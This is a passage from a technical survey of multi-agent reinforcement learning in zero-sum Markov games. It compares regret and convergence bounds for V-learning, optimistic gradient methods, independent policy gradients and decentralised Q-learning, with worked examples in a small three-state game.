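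If the learner gives all the local weight at each state to the table with the lowest prediction there, the drift is zero or negative whatever the opponent does. In the example, the learner would follow A at the risky state. But if A's global weight is very small by then, the factor q/w is huge and the scores are extremely noisy. The learner therefore chooses q to minimise the drift plus λ times a measure of the noise. It assumes the worst possible transitions, because a hidden action that the opponent has not played before could lead anywhere. It solves this problem backwards from the last step, one state at a time, and at the first step q equals w. Liu and colleagues prove that the minimum is at most 2(A + 1)Sλ per episode, where losses are divided by H and S counts the states of all steps.

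The rest of the regret bound is a balance between two terms. If there are N tables, the mirror descent updates contribute order (H log N + S log A)/λ over the whole run. The number of tables is at most (HK + 1)^S, so log N is only about S log(HK). Without logarithms the total is of order HS/λ + ASλK. With λ = √(H/(AK)), both terms equal S√(HAK), and undoing the division by H gives an empirical Nash-value regret of order

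H^(3/2) S√(AK)

The bound holds with high probability even against an opponent who sees the learner's policy for the coming episode before choosing its own, as long as the opponent cannot foresee the random draws. For the two-step game with 4 million episodes, where S is 3, the bound is 24,000 ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 320,000 for V-OL. It exceeds the single-agent lower bound, which is of order H√(SAK), by a factor of √(HS), so its dependence on K and A is the best possible.

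### What the √K rate costs

The regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of tables, but the learner has to store and update them all. In the two-step game with K = 4 million, each of the two second-step states has about 4 million possible predictions, so there are 1.6 × 10¹³ tables. Storing one number for every table, state and action takes about 770 terabytes. The bound on the running time, of order S²KN^(7/2), exceeds 10⁵³ operations.

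A coarser grid would help in a game this small. Rounding predictions to multiples of 1/(H√K) would add only order H√K to the regret and would cut the number of tables to about 4 million. But the number of tables still grows exponentially with the number of states. With twenty states after the first step, the same grid has about 10⁶⁶ tables.

Liu and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach the √K rate, and nobody appears to have published one as of early December 2026. For now, the practical options are V-OL and the restarting version of epoch V-learning, which both need little computation and have a worst-case rate of K^(2/3).

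More computation would not improve on the √K rate while the opponent's actions stay hidden. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) cites a result of Ito and colleagues that regret against the minimax value must be of order √T over T rounds, even when the learner knows that the game is one of a fixed, finite list of two-by-two matrix games. If the learner sees the opponent's actions, Zhang's algorithm has regret of at most a constant times log²(eT) in any fixed matrix game. The constant depends on the payoffs and can be large, so the advantage may appear only after many rounds. The result does not extend to games with several states.

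### A √K bound against a weaker benchmark

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves an earlier √K bound that bears on this question, though it may not settle it. In its setting, each state and action has a set of possible distributions over rewards and next states, and nature may pick any of them each time, depending on everything that has happened. The learner does not know these sets. When nature can hold the expected remaining reward to at most 1, the paper's algorithm has regret of order H√(S³AK) over K episodes. Appel and Kosoy present this as an improvement on the K^(2/3) rate of Tian and colleagues.

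In their model, though, nature picks the outcome after the learner's action, so the benchmark is the value of a game in which the opponent moves second. In the two-step game, an opponent who sees player 1's action can always choose the other one. Play then reaches G with probability 1/4, and player 1 earns a reward there with probability 1/4, so the benchmark is 1/16, a quarter of the minimax value. Suppose the opponent always plays 0 in some episodes and always plays 1 in others. Every set of distributions that fits this behaviour must allow a mismatch at each state, whichever action the learner takes, so Appel and Kosoy's theorem guarantees only about 1/16 per episode. The empirical Nash value against the same opponent is 1/4. Liu and colleagues raise this objection in both of their papers. The weaker benchmark does allow a guarantee against an adversary who reacts to the learner's actual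 action, which none of the V-learning bounds covers.

The guarantee is stronger when the opponent is predictable. If the opponent never changes its policy, a single distribution for each state and action describes its behaviour, and the benchmark rises to what a best response to that policy would earn.

Their method is also very different from V-learning. The learner forecasts the outcome of each possible policy with a kind of prediction market, in which a bettor for each hypothesis about the environment bets against the current forecast. Bettors whose hypotheses repeatedly predict better than the forecast gain wealth, which gives them more influence on it. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the forecast reward is higher than the actual reward. The learner then picks a policy that either does well or reveals which hypotheses are false. This algorithm is not computationally efficient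 either. Appel and Kosoy, too, ask whether a polynomial-time algorithm could reach the √T rate, even for their weaker benchmark.

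## Optimistic gradient descent in discounted games

V-learning constructs its equilibria from the record of past play, and its guarantees do not cover the policies that the players hold when training stops. In two-player zero-sum games, gradient methods can work without this record. Each player keeps one stationary policy, plays it and adjusts it in small steps. Plain gradient steps do not lead to an equilibrium even in a game with a single state, but a small change to the step, known as optimism, fixes this. Wei and colleagues extended this method to discounted games with many states.

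### Optimism in one matrix game

In matching pennies, two players each choose 0 or 1. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/2. Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 play 0. Player 1's expected payoff is 2q − 1 from playing 0 and 1 − 2q from playing 1.

In gradient descent/ascent, player 1 adds η times the expected payoff of each action to that action's probability, and then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities, a step called projection. With two actions, p changes by η/2 times the difference between their payoffs, cut off at 0 and 1. Player 2 does the same with the opposite sign. In matching pennies the updates are

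p ← p + η(2q − 1)

q ← q − η(2p − 1)

In optimistic gradient descent/ascent (OGDA), each player keeps a base mix as well as the mix it plays. After every round, it moves the base mix by an ordinary gradient step. It then takes a second step of the same size from the new base mix, using the same payoffs, and plays the result in the next round. The second step does not change the base mix.

In the table, both methods start at p = 0.7 and q = 0.5 with η = 0.2. The distance is the straight-line distance from (p, q) to the equilibrium at (0.5, 0.5).

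| Round | Plain: p | Plain: q | Plain: distance | OGDA: p | OGDA: q | OGDA: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
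| 7 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| 14 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

Under plain updates, the players circle the equilibrium and drift about 8% further out each round, until player 2's probability hits 1 in round 14. They drift because each plain step is tangent to the circle and so ends outside it. OGDA's first extra step also carries the players outwards, but after that the distance falls by about a tenth per round. The extra step uses the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones, so each player responds to where the opponent is heading, which bends the path inwards.

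*Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that this happens in every zero-sum matrix game, even one with several equilibria. The squared distance to the set of equilibria shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, which is called linear convergence. The theorem requires η ≤ 1/(8L), where L measures how strongly the payoffs react to changes in the players' mixes, but according to a footnote the proof still works for any η below 1/(2L). In matching pennies L is 2, so only the footnote's bound covers the step size in the table.

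Older extragradient methods also converge, but they need the payoffs at a trial point before each real move, so both players would have to play an extra round. OGDA needs the payoffs only once per round.

### The payoffs a player has to know

Player 1's update depends on player 2's probability q only through the average payoff of each of player 1's own actions. If player 2 keeps q at 0.26 for a while, player 1 loses 0.48 per round on average when it plays 0 and wins 0.48 when it plays 1. Player 1 can measure both numbers from its own winnings without seeing player 2's actions. The same is true with any number of actions, because the gradient of a player's expected payoff is the list of its actions' expected payoffs.

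The measurement takes time, however, and the opponent must hold its mix still, or nearly still, while the player averages.

### One optimiser per state and a slow critic

For a discounted game, Wei and colleagues run a separate copy of OGDA at every state. Player 1 keeps a base policy x̂(s) and a played policy x(s) for each state s, and player 2 keeps ŷ(s) and y(s). A component they call the critic stores a value V(s) for each state, starting at 0. In iteration t, the players use the critic's old values to define a matrix game at every state:

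Qₜ(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ E[Vₜ₋₁(s′)]

Player 1 needs only the expected payoff of each of its own actions in that game,

gₜ(s, a) = E[Qₜ(s, a, b)], with b drawn from yₜ(s)

and takes the two steps of OGDA:

x̂ₜ₊₁(s) = projection of x̂ₜ(s) + η gₜ(s)

xₜ₊₁(s) = projection of x̂ₜ₊₁(s) + η gₜ(s)

Player 2 does the same with its own actions and a minus sign. Finally, the critic moves each value towards ρₜ(s), the average payoff that the two current policies produce in the matrix game at s:

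Vₜ(s) = (1 − αₜ) Vₜ₋₁(s) + αₜ ρₜ(s)

The policy step size η is constant, while the critic's rate αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t) falls towards zero. This is V-learning's rate with H set to 2/(1 − γ), twice the effective length of the game. For γ = 1/2, H is 4 and the rates are 1, 5/6, 5/7, 5/8 and so on. The joint table Qₜ appears only in the definitions, and no player has to store it.

In the three-state example with γ = 1/2, let both players start by randomising evenly. In the first iteration all values are 0, so the players' actions at X make no difference and they learn only at G. The critic then sets V(G) to 1/2, the average payment there. In the second iteration a match at X is worth 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/16 and a mismatch 1/16, so the players can now learn at X too. The critic moves V(X) to 5/6 × 1/8, about 0.10, and V(X) approaches 1/6 in later iterations.

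### Why the critic has to be slow

If we instead gave each state the true values of the players' current policies, which some papers call "eager" updating, the game at X would swing whenever the players' policies at G did. Decentralised Q-learning updates its value estimates slowly to avoid this problem.

The swings can also mislead the players systematically. Suppose that the average payment at G alternates between 3/4 and 1/4, and that player 2 plays 0 at X with probability 3/4 while the payment is high and 1/4 while it is low. Player 2 then plays 0 half the time, so its average play gives player 1 no reason to prefer either action. Counting only the payment at G, action 0 at X is worth 1/2 × 5/8 × 3/4 = 15/64 in the high periods and 1/2 × 3/8 × 1/4 = 3/64 in the low ones, an average of 9/64. Action 1 averages 7/64. Player 1 therefore drifts towards action 0 because player 2's play and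 the payment at G oscillate together. With a slow critic, V(G) would stay close to 1/2 and the two actions would be worth about the same.

*Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) tests slow and eager critics in a game with two steps, four states and two actions per player, where payoffs in the first step are about a tenth as large as in the second. All the methods received exact payoffs. With exponential weights and a slow critic, the duality gap of the averaged policy fell like T^(−0.57) over runs of up to ten million iterations. With exponential weights and eager values, it fell at best like T^(−0.31), and with a large step size it did not seem to converge. The players' second-step policies approached equilibrium with either critic. In the first step, the eager version kept oscillating around a point away from equilibrium, as one would expect if the second step's swings were biasing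 it. The experiment did not use OGDA-style gradient steps, and the game was built to exaggerate the effect, so the results show that eager values can hurt convergence but not how often they do.

### What the two theorems guarantee

In practice the players know the payoffs only approximately. Let ε bound the error in each player's list of action payoffs gₜ(s) and in the critic's targets ρₜ(s). The theorems concern the base policies, which differ from the played ones by at most one small step. S is the total number of states in the game.

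For the average over T iterations of the duality gap, taken at the worst state, Wei and colleagues prove a bound of order

S/(η(1 − γ)²) × √(log T/T) + S√ε/(√η (1 − γ)²)

For the last iterate, they bound the squared distance between the players' policies and the equilibrium policies, averaged over the states, by a quantity of order

S²/(η⁴C⁴(1 − γ)⁴T) + ε/(ηC²(1 − γ)³)

With exact payoffs, the terms in ε vanish and both bounds go to zero as the number of iterations grows, but they level off if the error is fixed above zero.

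The game's constant C is defined by fixing future values at equilibrium, which makes each state a matrix game. At every state, the duality gap of any pair of mixes is then at least C times their distance from equilibrium. C is small when players can be far from equilibrium and lose almost nothing, because the payoffs then hardly push them back. In a two-action game like those in the example, C is the difference between the payoffs for a match and a mismatch, divided by √2. This difference is 1/2 at G and 1/8 at X, while at B every policy is an equilibrium policy, so X determines C, which is about 0.09. If a match at X were worth only 1/800 more than a mismatch, C would be 100 times smaller and the first term of the last-iterate bound would be 10⁸ times larger. The bound on the average gap does not contain C, so it is safer to quote for an unknown game.

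Both players use the same step sizes and both converge. In an earlier method based on independent policy gradients, one player had to learn much more slowly than the other, and only the slower player was guaranteed to approach its equilibrium policy.

### The proof as a contest between penalties and bonuses

The proof follows the distance D between the base policies and the set of equilibria. In a single matrix game, write zₜ for the two played mixes taken together and ẑₜ for the two base mixes. One iteration changes the distance by

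D²ₜ₊₁ ≤ D²ₜ + η²‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖² − (‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖² + ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖²)

Wei and colleagues call the positive term an instability penalty, because OGDA uses the previous round's payoffs as a forecast, and the forecast is wrong to the extent that the players have moved since. They call the negative terms an instability bonus, because the same kind of movement also brings the players closer to equilibrium. The players move from zₜ₋₁ to the base mix ẑₜ and then to zₜ, and the bonuses from the previous and current iterations already count these two steps. The penalty carries the small factor η², so for η up to 1/8 it cancels at most half of the bonuses.

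The remaining bonus is at least of order η² times the squared duality gap, because players with much to gain take large steps. Summing over all iterations bounds the sum of the squared gaps by order 1/η², and therefore the average gap by order 1/(η√T). Since the gap is at least C times the distance, the remaining bonus also removes a fixed share of D² in every round, which gives linear convergence.

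In a game with many states, each state has two more sources of error. The matrix game Qₜ changes between iterations, which makes the forecast even less accurate. Qₜ also differs from the equilibrium game Q*, so the players improve their policies using slightly wrong payoffs.

Qₜ moves only through the critic's values, which are weighted averages of past payoffs. The matrix game at one state therefore moves by at most a weighted sum of past policy movements at all the states, and those movements had bonuses of their own. Bounding the distance from Qₜ to Q* takes more work. The proof bounds this error at the next iteration by γ times the sum of a weighted average of past errors and the players' weighted regret. Because γ is below 1, the errors do not compound. The regret is again bounded by past movements, plus a term proportional to the critic's rate αₜ, which vanishes as αₜ goes to zero.

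If η is small enough, the bonuses outweigh the penalties when both are summed over states and iterations. A state's penalties can come from movements anywhere in the game, multiplied by powers of 1/(1 − γ), so η must be smaller when S or 1/(1 − γ) is larger. The last iterate is harder to analyze because a bonus and the penalty it has to offset may be many iterations apart. The proof weights the iterations so that the sums still cancel, but it gives only a rate of order 1/T, compared with the linear rate in matrix games.

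Song, Lee and Yang (2023) recovered the linear rate in *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?* OGDA without an averaging critic converges linearly once the policies are near an equilibrium, but may not get there from far away. The players therefore alternate it with a version that averages values, whose average policy approaches equilibrium at a rate of about 1/T from any starting point. They don't know in advance how near the policies must be, so the algorithm keeps lengthening the phases of both versions until the first converges linearly. In every iteration, each player receives its exact rewards and transition probabilities, averaged over the opponent's current policy. The player never sees that policy, but it gets far more information than the outcome of one action.

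### Estimating the payoffs from play

Players who see only states, their own actions and their own rewards can estimate the payoffs by freezing their policies. Wei and colleagues divide play into phases of L steps, one for each iteration of the algorithm. During a phase both players keep their policies and the critic's values fixed, except that at each step a player picks a uniformly random action with probability (1 − γ)ε/2. At the end of the phase, player 1 estimates gₜ(s, a) as the average of

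reward + γ Vₜ₋₁(next state)

over the steps at which it was in s and played a. Averaging the same quantity over all the steps in s gives ρₜ(s). Both players see the same states and can work out each other's rewards, so their critics agree without any communication.

Suppose that in one phase player 1 plays each action 1,000 times at X, while V(G) is 7/12 and V(B) is 1/12. Player 1 reaches G 610 times after playing 0 and 380 times after playing 1. Its estimates are 1/2 × (0.61 × 7/12 + 0.39 × 1/12) ≈ 0.194 for action 0 and 0.137 for action 1. It still does not know how often the players matched, but it does not need to, because every game that fits these frequencies gives it the same gradient.

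The random actions ensure that players keep sampling every action. An action that a player would otherwise never choose is played about once in every 1/ε visits, and estimating its payoff to within ε takes about 1/ε² observations. The phase length L is therefore of order 1/ε³, times (A³ + B³)/((1 − γ)μ) and logarithmic factors.

The theorem assumes that, from every state and under any stationary policies, the players reach every other state in an expected time of at most 1/μ steps. Chains with this property are called irreducible. In the example, the longest expected time is 8 steps, for instance from B to G when the players never match at X and so have a one-in-four chance of reaching G every two steps. If a match at X always led to G and a mismatch always led to B, two players who always played 0 would never see B, and the theorem would not apply. The irreducibility assumption takes the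 place of V-learning's exploration bonuses.

The players need about 1/ξ² iterations to bring the average duality gap down to ξ. They also need an error ε of order ξ², which requires phases of order 1/ξ⁶ steps, so the total is of order 1/ξ⁸ steps. To bring the squared distance of the last policies down to ξ, they need 1/ξ iterations with phases of order 1/ξ³ steps, for a total of order 1/ξ⁴. Since a squared distance of ξ is a distance of √ξ, halving the final distance multiplies this second total by 256, the same factor by which halving the average gap multiplies the first.

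The players also have to start and end their phases together. In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) point out that this is a form of coordination and that the players need to know a bound on the waiting time in advance. The researchers give a method that requires neither.

### Theory and practice in the three-state game

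The theorems allow a step size of at most

η = 10⁻⁴ × √((1 − γ)⁵/S)

With γ = 1/2 and S = 3, the step size η is about 10⁻⁵. With exact payoffs, the bound on the number of iterations needed for an average duality gap of ξ = 0.1 is S²/(η²(1 − γ)⁴ξ²), or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, ignoring an unspecified constant and logarithms. For the last iterate, the corresponding formula gives about 2 × 10²⁸ iterations to reach an average squared distance of 0.01. This number is so large mostly because η and C enter the formula to the fourth power.

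Both actions at G lead back to X, so a match there is worth exactly 1/2 more than a mismatch, whatever the critic's values are. The difference in matching pennies is 2, four times as large, so OGDA at G with η = 0.8 produces exactly the same probabilities as the OGDA columns of the table, which used η = 0.2. After the first few rounds, the distance from even randomisation halves about every 6 iterations. At X, where a match is worth only 1/8 more once V(G) has settled, it halves about every 140 iterations. With the permitted step size of 10⁻⁵, halving the distance takes about 53 billion iterations at G and 850 billion at X.

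So a step size almost 80,000 times the permitted one works very well in this game. With the permitted step, the algorithm would need roughly 10¹² iterations, so the bound of 10¹⁴ is too large by a factor of only about 100. The bound is pessimistic mostly because of the step-size condition, which has to cover the worst interaction between states that the proof cannot exclude.

Sampling makes the numbers even worse. For ξ = 0.1, the players have to know their payoffs to within about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. With A = B = 2 and μ = 1/8, each phase would take about 7 × 10²⁹ steps and the whole run about 10⁴⁴. Putting η = 0.8 into the same formulas, which the theorem does not permit, still gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ steps. The theorems allow for estimation errors that push the policies in the same harmful direction in every iteration, and an adversarial error of size ε can keep the players at a distance from equilibrium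 that depends on ε/η. Independent sampling errors mostly cancel over many small steps, but the analysis does not use this.

The theorems support using the extra step and the slow critic, but they don't give a usable step-size schedule. A reasonable approach is to start with a step size that suits the largest payoff differences in the game, lower it if the policies start to cycle, and then measure the result. This is easier than for V-learning because the output is one stationary policy per player.

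### Against an opponent with a fixed policy

The method is also rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense, which Wei and colleagues derive from the convergence theorem. If player 2 uses a fixed stationary policy, we can define a new game in which player 2 has a single action at each state, and the rewards and transition probabilities are the original ones averaged over its policy. Player 1's updates use only the payoffs of its own actions, so it behaves identically in both games. Player 2 also follows the algorithm in the new game, because it has only one action at each state. The theorem then shows that player 1 converges to a minimax policy of the new game, which is a best response to player 2's policy in the original game.

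For example, let player 2 always play 0. At G, action 0 earns player 1 3/4 and action 1 earns 1/4. With η = 0.8, player 1's base probability of playing 0 at G rises by 0.2 per iteration, from 0.5 to its cap of 1 in three iterations. If player 1 also learns to play 0 at X, its value at X is 3/8, compared with a minimax value of 1/6. The argument requires that the update not depend on the opponent's hidden actions. A learner that used those actions to compute a minimax policy of the original game would distinguish the two games.

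The theorem covers opponents who play a fixed policy. Wei and colleagues add that the algorithm also handles an opponent who eventually settles on a fixed policy, but they do not work out that case. Against an opponent who keeps changing policy, the algorithm has no regret bound like V-OL's.

### Optimistic methods for finite-horizon games

Finite-horizon games are easier to analyse because the matrix games at the last step never change. The players can converge there first, then at the step before that, and so on back to the start. Several later papers use this structure to improve on the √(log T/T) rate.

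*Policy Optimization for Markov Games* covers algorithms that combine a matrix-game rule at every state and step with a critic that uses V-learning's rate αₜ. Its general theorem shows that if the matrix-game rule has low weighted regret at every state and step, the weighted average of the players' policies at each state and step is close to a Nash equilibrium. This average is an ordinary Markov policy, unlike V-learning's resampled output. The paper then uses optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader, which is V-learning's exponential-weights rule with the latest payoffs counted a second time as a forecast, just as OGDA reuses the latest gradient. The duality gap after T iterations is of order T^(−5/6), and a modified version in which each player keeps its own value estimate reaches 1/T up to logarithms.

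Without the forecast, the regret of exponential weights gives a gap of order 1/√T. The forecast improves on this because, when both players change their policies slowly, the latest payoffs predict the next ones well, and each player's regret comes mostly from changes in the other's policy.

Yang and Ma (2022), in *O(T⁻¹) Convergence of Optimistic-Follow-the-Regularized-Leader in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, proved the 1/T rate for the unmodified algorithm and gave the constant. With step size 1/(8H²), the duality gap is at most

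2,560 × H⁵ log(AB)/T

For the two-step example, the bound is about 113,600/T. It falls below 1/2, the largest gap any pair of policies can have in this game, after about 230,000 iterations and below 0.1 after about 1.1 million. In a matrix game the two players' regrets always sum to at least zero, so a bound on the sum also limits each regret. In a Markov game the sum can be negative, because the payoffs come from a critic that is still learning. Yang and Ma show that it falls below zero by at most about the error in the critic's values, which is enough to extend the argument backward from the last step to the first.

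*Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Cen, Chi and colleagues, 2022) proves a last-iterate guarantee at a similar rate in both kinds of game. Its method adds a small reward for randomness to each player's payoff, which makes the players converge linearly to a smoothed equilibrium. The reward is small enough that this equilibrium is nearly a Nash equilibrium. The number of iterations is of order S/((1 − γ)⁵ε) in discounted games and H³/ε in finite-horizon games, where ε is now the duality gap. For a gap of 0.1, these come to 960 and 80 in the two versions of the example, ignoring constants and logarithms.

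| Method | Kind of game | Feedback per iteration | Policy that the bound covers | Duality gap after T iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Discounted | Own-action payoffs at every state, with error up to ε | Average gap of the base policies | √(log T/T), plus a term in √ε |
| Song, Lee and Yang | Discounted | Exact own-action rewards and transitions | Last | Shrinks exponentially |
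| Cen and colleagues | Both | Full information | Last | 1/T |
| *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* | Finite-horizon | Full information | Weighted average | T^(−5/6), or 1/T if modified |
| Yang and Ma | Finite-horizon | Full information | Weighted average | 1/T |

"Full information" here means that in every iteration the players have the exact expected payoff of each action at every state and step, whether or not play would reach that state at that step. Yang and Ma's algorithm takes the reward function and transition probabilities as inputs. A player updates its policy using only the payoffs of its own actions, so it does not have to know the opponent's policy, but something has to supply those payoffs exactly. This is realistic for a designer who has written the simulator and wants to compute an equilibrium, but it is not the hidden-action setting.

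Players who learn from samples cannot expect the 1/T rate, because noise limits them to one of order 1/√T even in the simplest games. *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* leaves open whether the guarantee for state-by-state averages holds at all when players learn from samples.

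## Learning from a single stream of play

Phased OGDA requires both players to freeze their policies at the same time and to know in advance how long the game can take to get from one state to another. Several methods drop one or both requirements and let each player update after every episode or every step. They differ mainly in whether one player's policy, an average of past policies, or both players' current policies converge.

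### One slow player and one fast player

In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, the players update once per episode. Each episode ends with some positive probability after every step, which is one way to interpret a discount factor, and the game then restarts. The players see many short streams of play instead of one long one.

At the end of an episode, a player adds up its rewards to get R. For every step at which it played action a in state s, it adds R/π(a | s) to an estimated gradient, which has one entry per state and action. It then moves its policy a small step along this estimate and projects the result back to valid probabilities. Suppose both players in the three-state game play each action with probability 1/2, and player 1 plays 0 at X, reaches G, plays 1 there and receives a total reward of 1 before the game stops. Its estimate is 2 for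 action 0 at X, 2 for action 1 at G and 0 everywhere else. The estimate from a single episode is very noisy but correct on average. Rarely played actions would produce very large entries, as in EXP3 without implicit exploration, so each player also plays a random action with a small fixed probability.

With equal step sizes, the players could circle each other as they do in matching pennies. Giving one player a much smaller step size prevents this. For a final error of ε, the slow player's step size in the theorem is of order ε^10.5 and the fast player's is of order ε⁶. For ε = 0.1, the fast player's steps are about 30,000 times as large. The fast player therefore stays close to a best response to the slow player's current policy, so the slow player in effect runs gradient descent on its worst-case loss.

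Gradient descent can get stuck when the function is not convex, and the value function is not convex. The proof avoids this problem with a property called gradient domination, which means that if the opponent's policy stays fixed, a player who can gain almost nothing from a small change to its policy can gain only a little from a large one. The limit on that gain depends on whether episodes start often enough in the states that best responses visit, because random actions alone may rarely reach a remote state.

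After a polynomial number of episodes, the slow player's policies are within ε of minimax on average over the run. The theorem does not cover the fast player. In matching pennies, if the slow player chooses each action with probability close to 1/2, the fast player is nearly indifferent between its actions and may well play the same one every time. A designer who controls both players can repeat the run with the roles swapped to get the guarantee for the other player. Independent players can't do this, and they also have to agree beforehand which of them will be slow.

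The paper also tested extragradient steps with equal step sizes on small random games, and the policies converged. But it gives no proof of convergence, even for a game with one state in which the actions determine the probability of stopping, because the standard condition for proving convergence fails there. The paper leaves the question open.

### Decentralised Q-learning

Sayin and colleagues give both players the same rule and let them learn from one unbroken stream. For each state s, a player keeps a q-value for each of its own actions, a state value v(s) and a count c of its visits. At each step, it does the following:

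1. It plays action a with probability π(a) proportional to exp(q(s, a)/τ), where the temperature τ depends on c. This is a smoothed best response.
2. It observes the reward r and the next state s′, and changes q(s, a) by min{1, α/π(a)} × (r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a)).
3. It changes v(s) by β × (Σ π(a) q(s, a) − v(s)), which moves v(s) towards the average of the q-values.

As in the matrix-game version, dividing by π(a) keeps all the entries moving at the same average rate. The step size β has to shrink faster than α. Sayin and colleagues used α = c^(−0.9) and β = 1/c in their simulations. With these settings, the q-values still move only about four times as fast as v after a million visits to a state.

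The method avoids the hidden-action problem because it never fills in a joint table. Player 1 still cannot tell from its q-values whether player 2 could reverse an action's advantage, but it does not have to commit to a policy based on them. If player 2 does reverse the advantage, the q-values change and player 1 shifts its probabilities.

For this to work, the q-values have to keep up with changes in the opponent's play, which is why the state values are updated slowly. The players keep separate value estimates, and neither has to know that the game is zero-sum or even that it has an opponent. Their estimates do not sum to zero at first, so the matrix games at the states are not quite zero-sum. Sayin and colleagues prove that this discrepancy vanishes.

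How close the value estimates get to the minimax values depends on the game. If some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other, the players can keep the temperature above a positive floor, and the estimates end up within a fixed distance of the minimax values. In the three-state game, the bound on this distance is at best about 14 times the floor. If every sequence of actions can lead to every state, the temperature can go to zero and the estimates converge to the minimax values. The three-state game meets this stronger condition because it moves from X to G and to B with probability at least 1/4 each, whatever the players do.

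However, the temperature has to fall extremely slowly. With the schedule used in the simulations, it starts at 0.07 and is still about 0.065 after ten million visits to a state, so the exact limit matters little in a run of realistic length.

The theorem covers the value estimates and a weighted average of each player's past mixes, but not their current mixes, and it gives no convergence rate. Cai and colleagues do not count the method as convergent because the policies may still cycle.

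### Playing an average of best responses

*A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* bounds the error of a related method after a finite number of steps. As Donmez and colleagues describe it, each player's policy moves gradually towards a smoothed best response, and the state values change only at the end of an inner loop, so this method also works in batches. According to Zhang, *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) studies the same kind of method and bounds the expected duality gap of the final policies by order t^(−1/8) after t steps. It assumes that visits to a state have no fixed period, whichever deterministic stationary policies the players use. The three-state game breaks this condition because play returns to X at every second step.

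Donmez and colleagues removed the inner loop in 2026 with what they call actor-dual-critic dynamics. The fast critic is the q-table of Sayin and colleagues, and the slow critic is the state value v. Between them is an actor, which is the policy that the player uses. At every step and for every state, the actor moves a small distance towards the best response to the current q-values, mixed with a fixed amount ε of random play:

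π(s) ← π(s) + α × (best response with exploration − π(s))

The step sizes at step k are (k + 1)^(−ρ), with the smallest ρ for the q-values, a larger one for the actor and ρ = 1 for the state values. The policy is a running average of past best responses. In a zero-sum matrix game, such averages approach equilibrium even when the best responses keep changing abruptly. Because the player acts on this average, the guarantee covers the policies actually played, unlike the theorem for decentralised Q-learning.

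The exploration never fades, so the players only reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. Its error is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward. For γ = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.08, about half the value of X. The theorem also requires that the game can move from any state to any other in a single step, whatever the players do. The three-state game fails this condition too, because it never moves directly from G to B. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and Donmez and colleagues only sketch the zero-sum proof.

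They give a full proof for games in which all players receive the same payoff. These games may have many equilibria with different values. The proof relies on the fact that moving towards a greedy response never lowers a player's payoff, as estimated by its q-values. The common value therefore gradually rises, apart from vanishing errors, until it settles. The method uses greedy responses because this argument can fail for smoothed best responses.

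### Entropy with a shrinking weight

Cai and colleagues proved the first rate for the current policies of players who neither coordinate nor know anything about the game's speed. Their starting point is a matrix game in which both players run EXP3 with implicit exploration. They add one term to the estimated loss of each action:

ĝ(a) = (loss/(x(a) + βₜ) if the player chose a, and 0 otherwise) + εₜ ln x(a)

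Here x(a) is the current probability of action a. The player multiplies each probability by exp(−ηₜ ĝ(a)) and rescales, keeping every probability above a tiny floor. The logarithm of a small probability is very negative, so the extra term lowers the loss of rare actions and moves the probabilities closer to equal. This term is the gradient of an entropy bonus, the reward for randomness that Cen and colleagues use.

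With this bonus, the game has exactly one equilibrium. In each round, the players' distance from it is multiplied by about 1 − ηₜεₜ, apart from noise. It is an equilibrium of the original game only up to an error of order εₜ, so the weight εₜ has to shrink over time. If it shrinks too fast, the bonus becomes too weak to damp the noise. Cai and colleagues choose εₜ = t^(−1/8), which is still 0.18 after a million rounds. The duality gap then shrinks like t^(−1/8) with high probability and like t^(−1/6) in expectation.

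For discounted games, each player runs this rule at every state, replacing the payoff with the reward plus γ times the next state's value, and updates the state values slowly. In the method of Cen and colleagues, each player needed to know the entropy of the other's policy to update the values. Cai and colleagues leave the entropy out of the value update, so the players exchange nothing. The policies and values then refer to slightly different games, and the proof has to bound the mismatch.

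They need the same assumption as phased OGDA, a bound L on the expected time between any two states, but the players do not have to know L. For any ν > 0 fixed in advance, the duality gap is of order t^(−1/(9+ν)). The bound also contains the factor L^(2+1/ν). In the three-state game L is 8, and this factor is 512 for ν = 1 but about 7 × 10¹⁰ for ν = 0.1. For any ν, halving the bound takes more than 500 times as many steps.

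Without any assumption on L, the players may hardly ever visit some states, so they can't be expected to learn good policies there. Cai and colleagues therefore define a weaker goal, path convergence. If the players were to play an equilibrium from the next step on, their decision in the current state would be a matrix game, and their current mixed strategies would have a duality gap in that game. Path convergence means that this gap, averaged over time, goes to zero.

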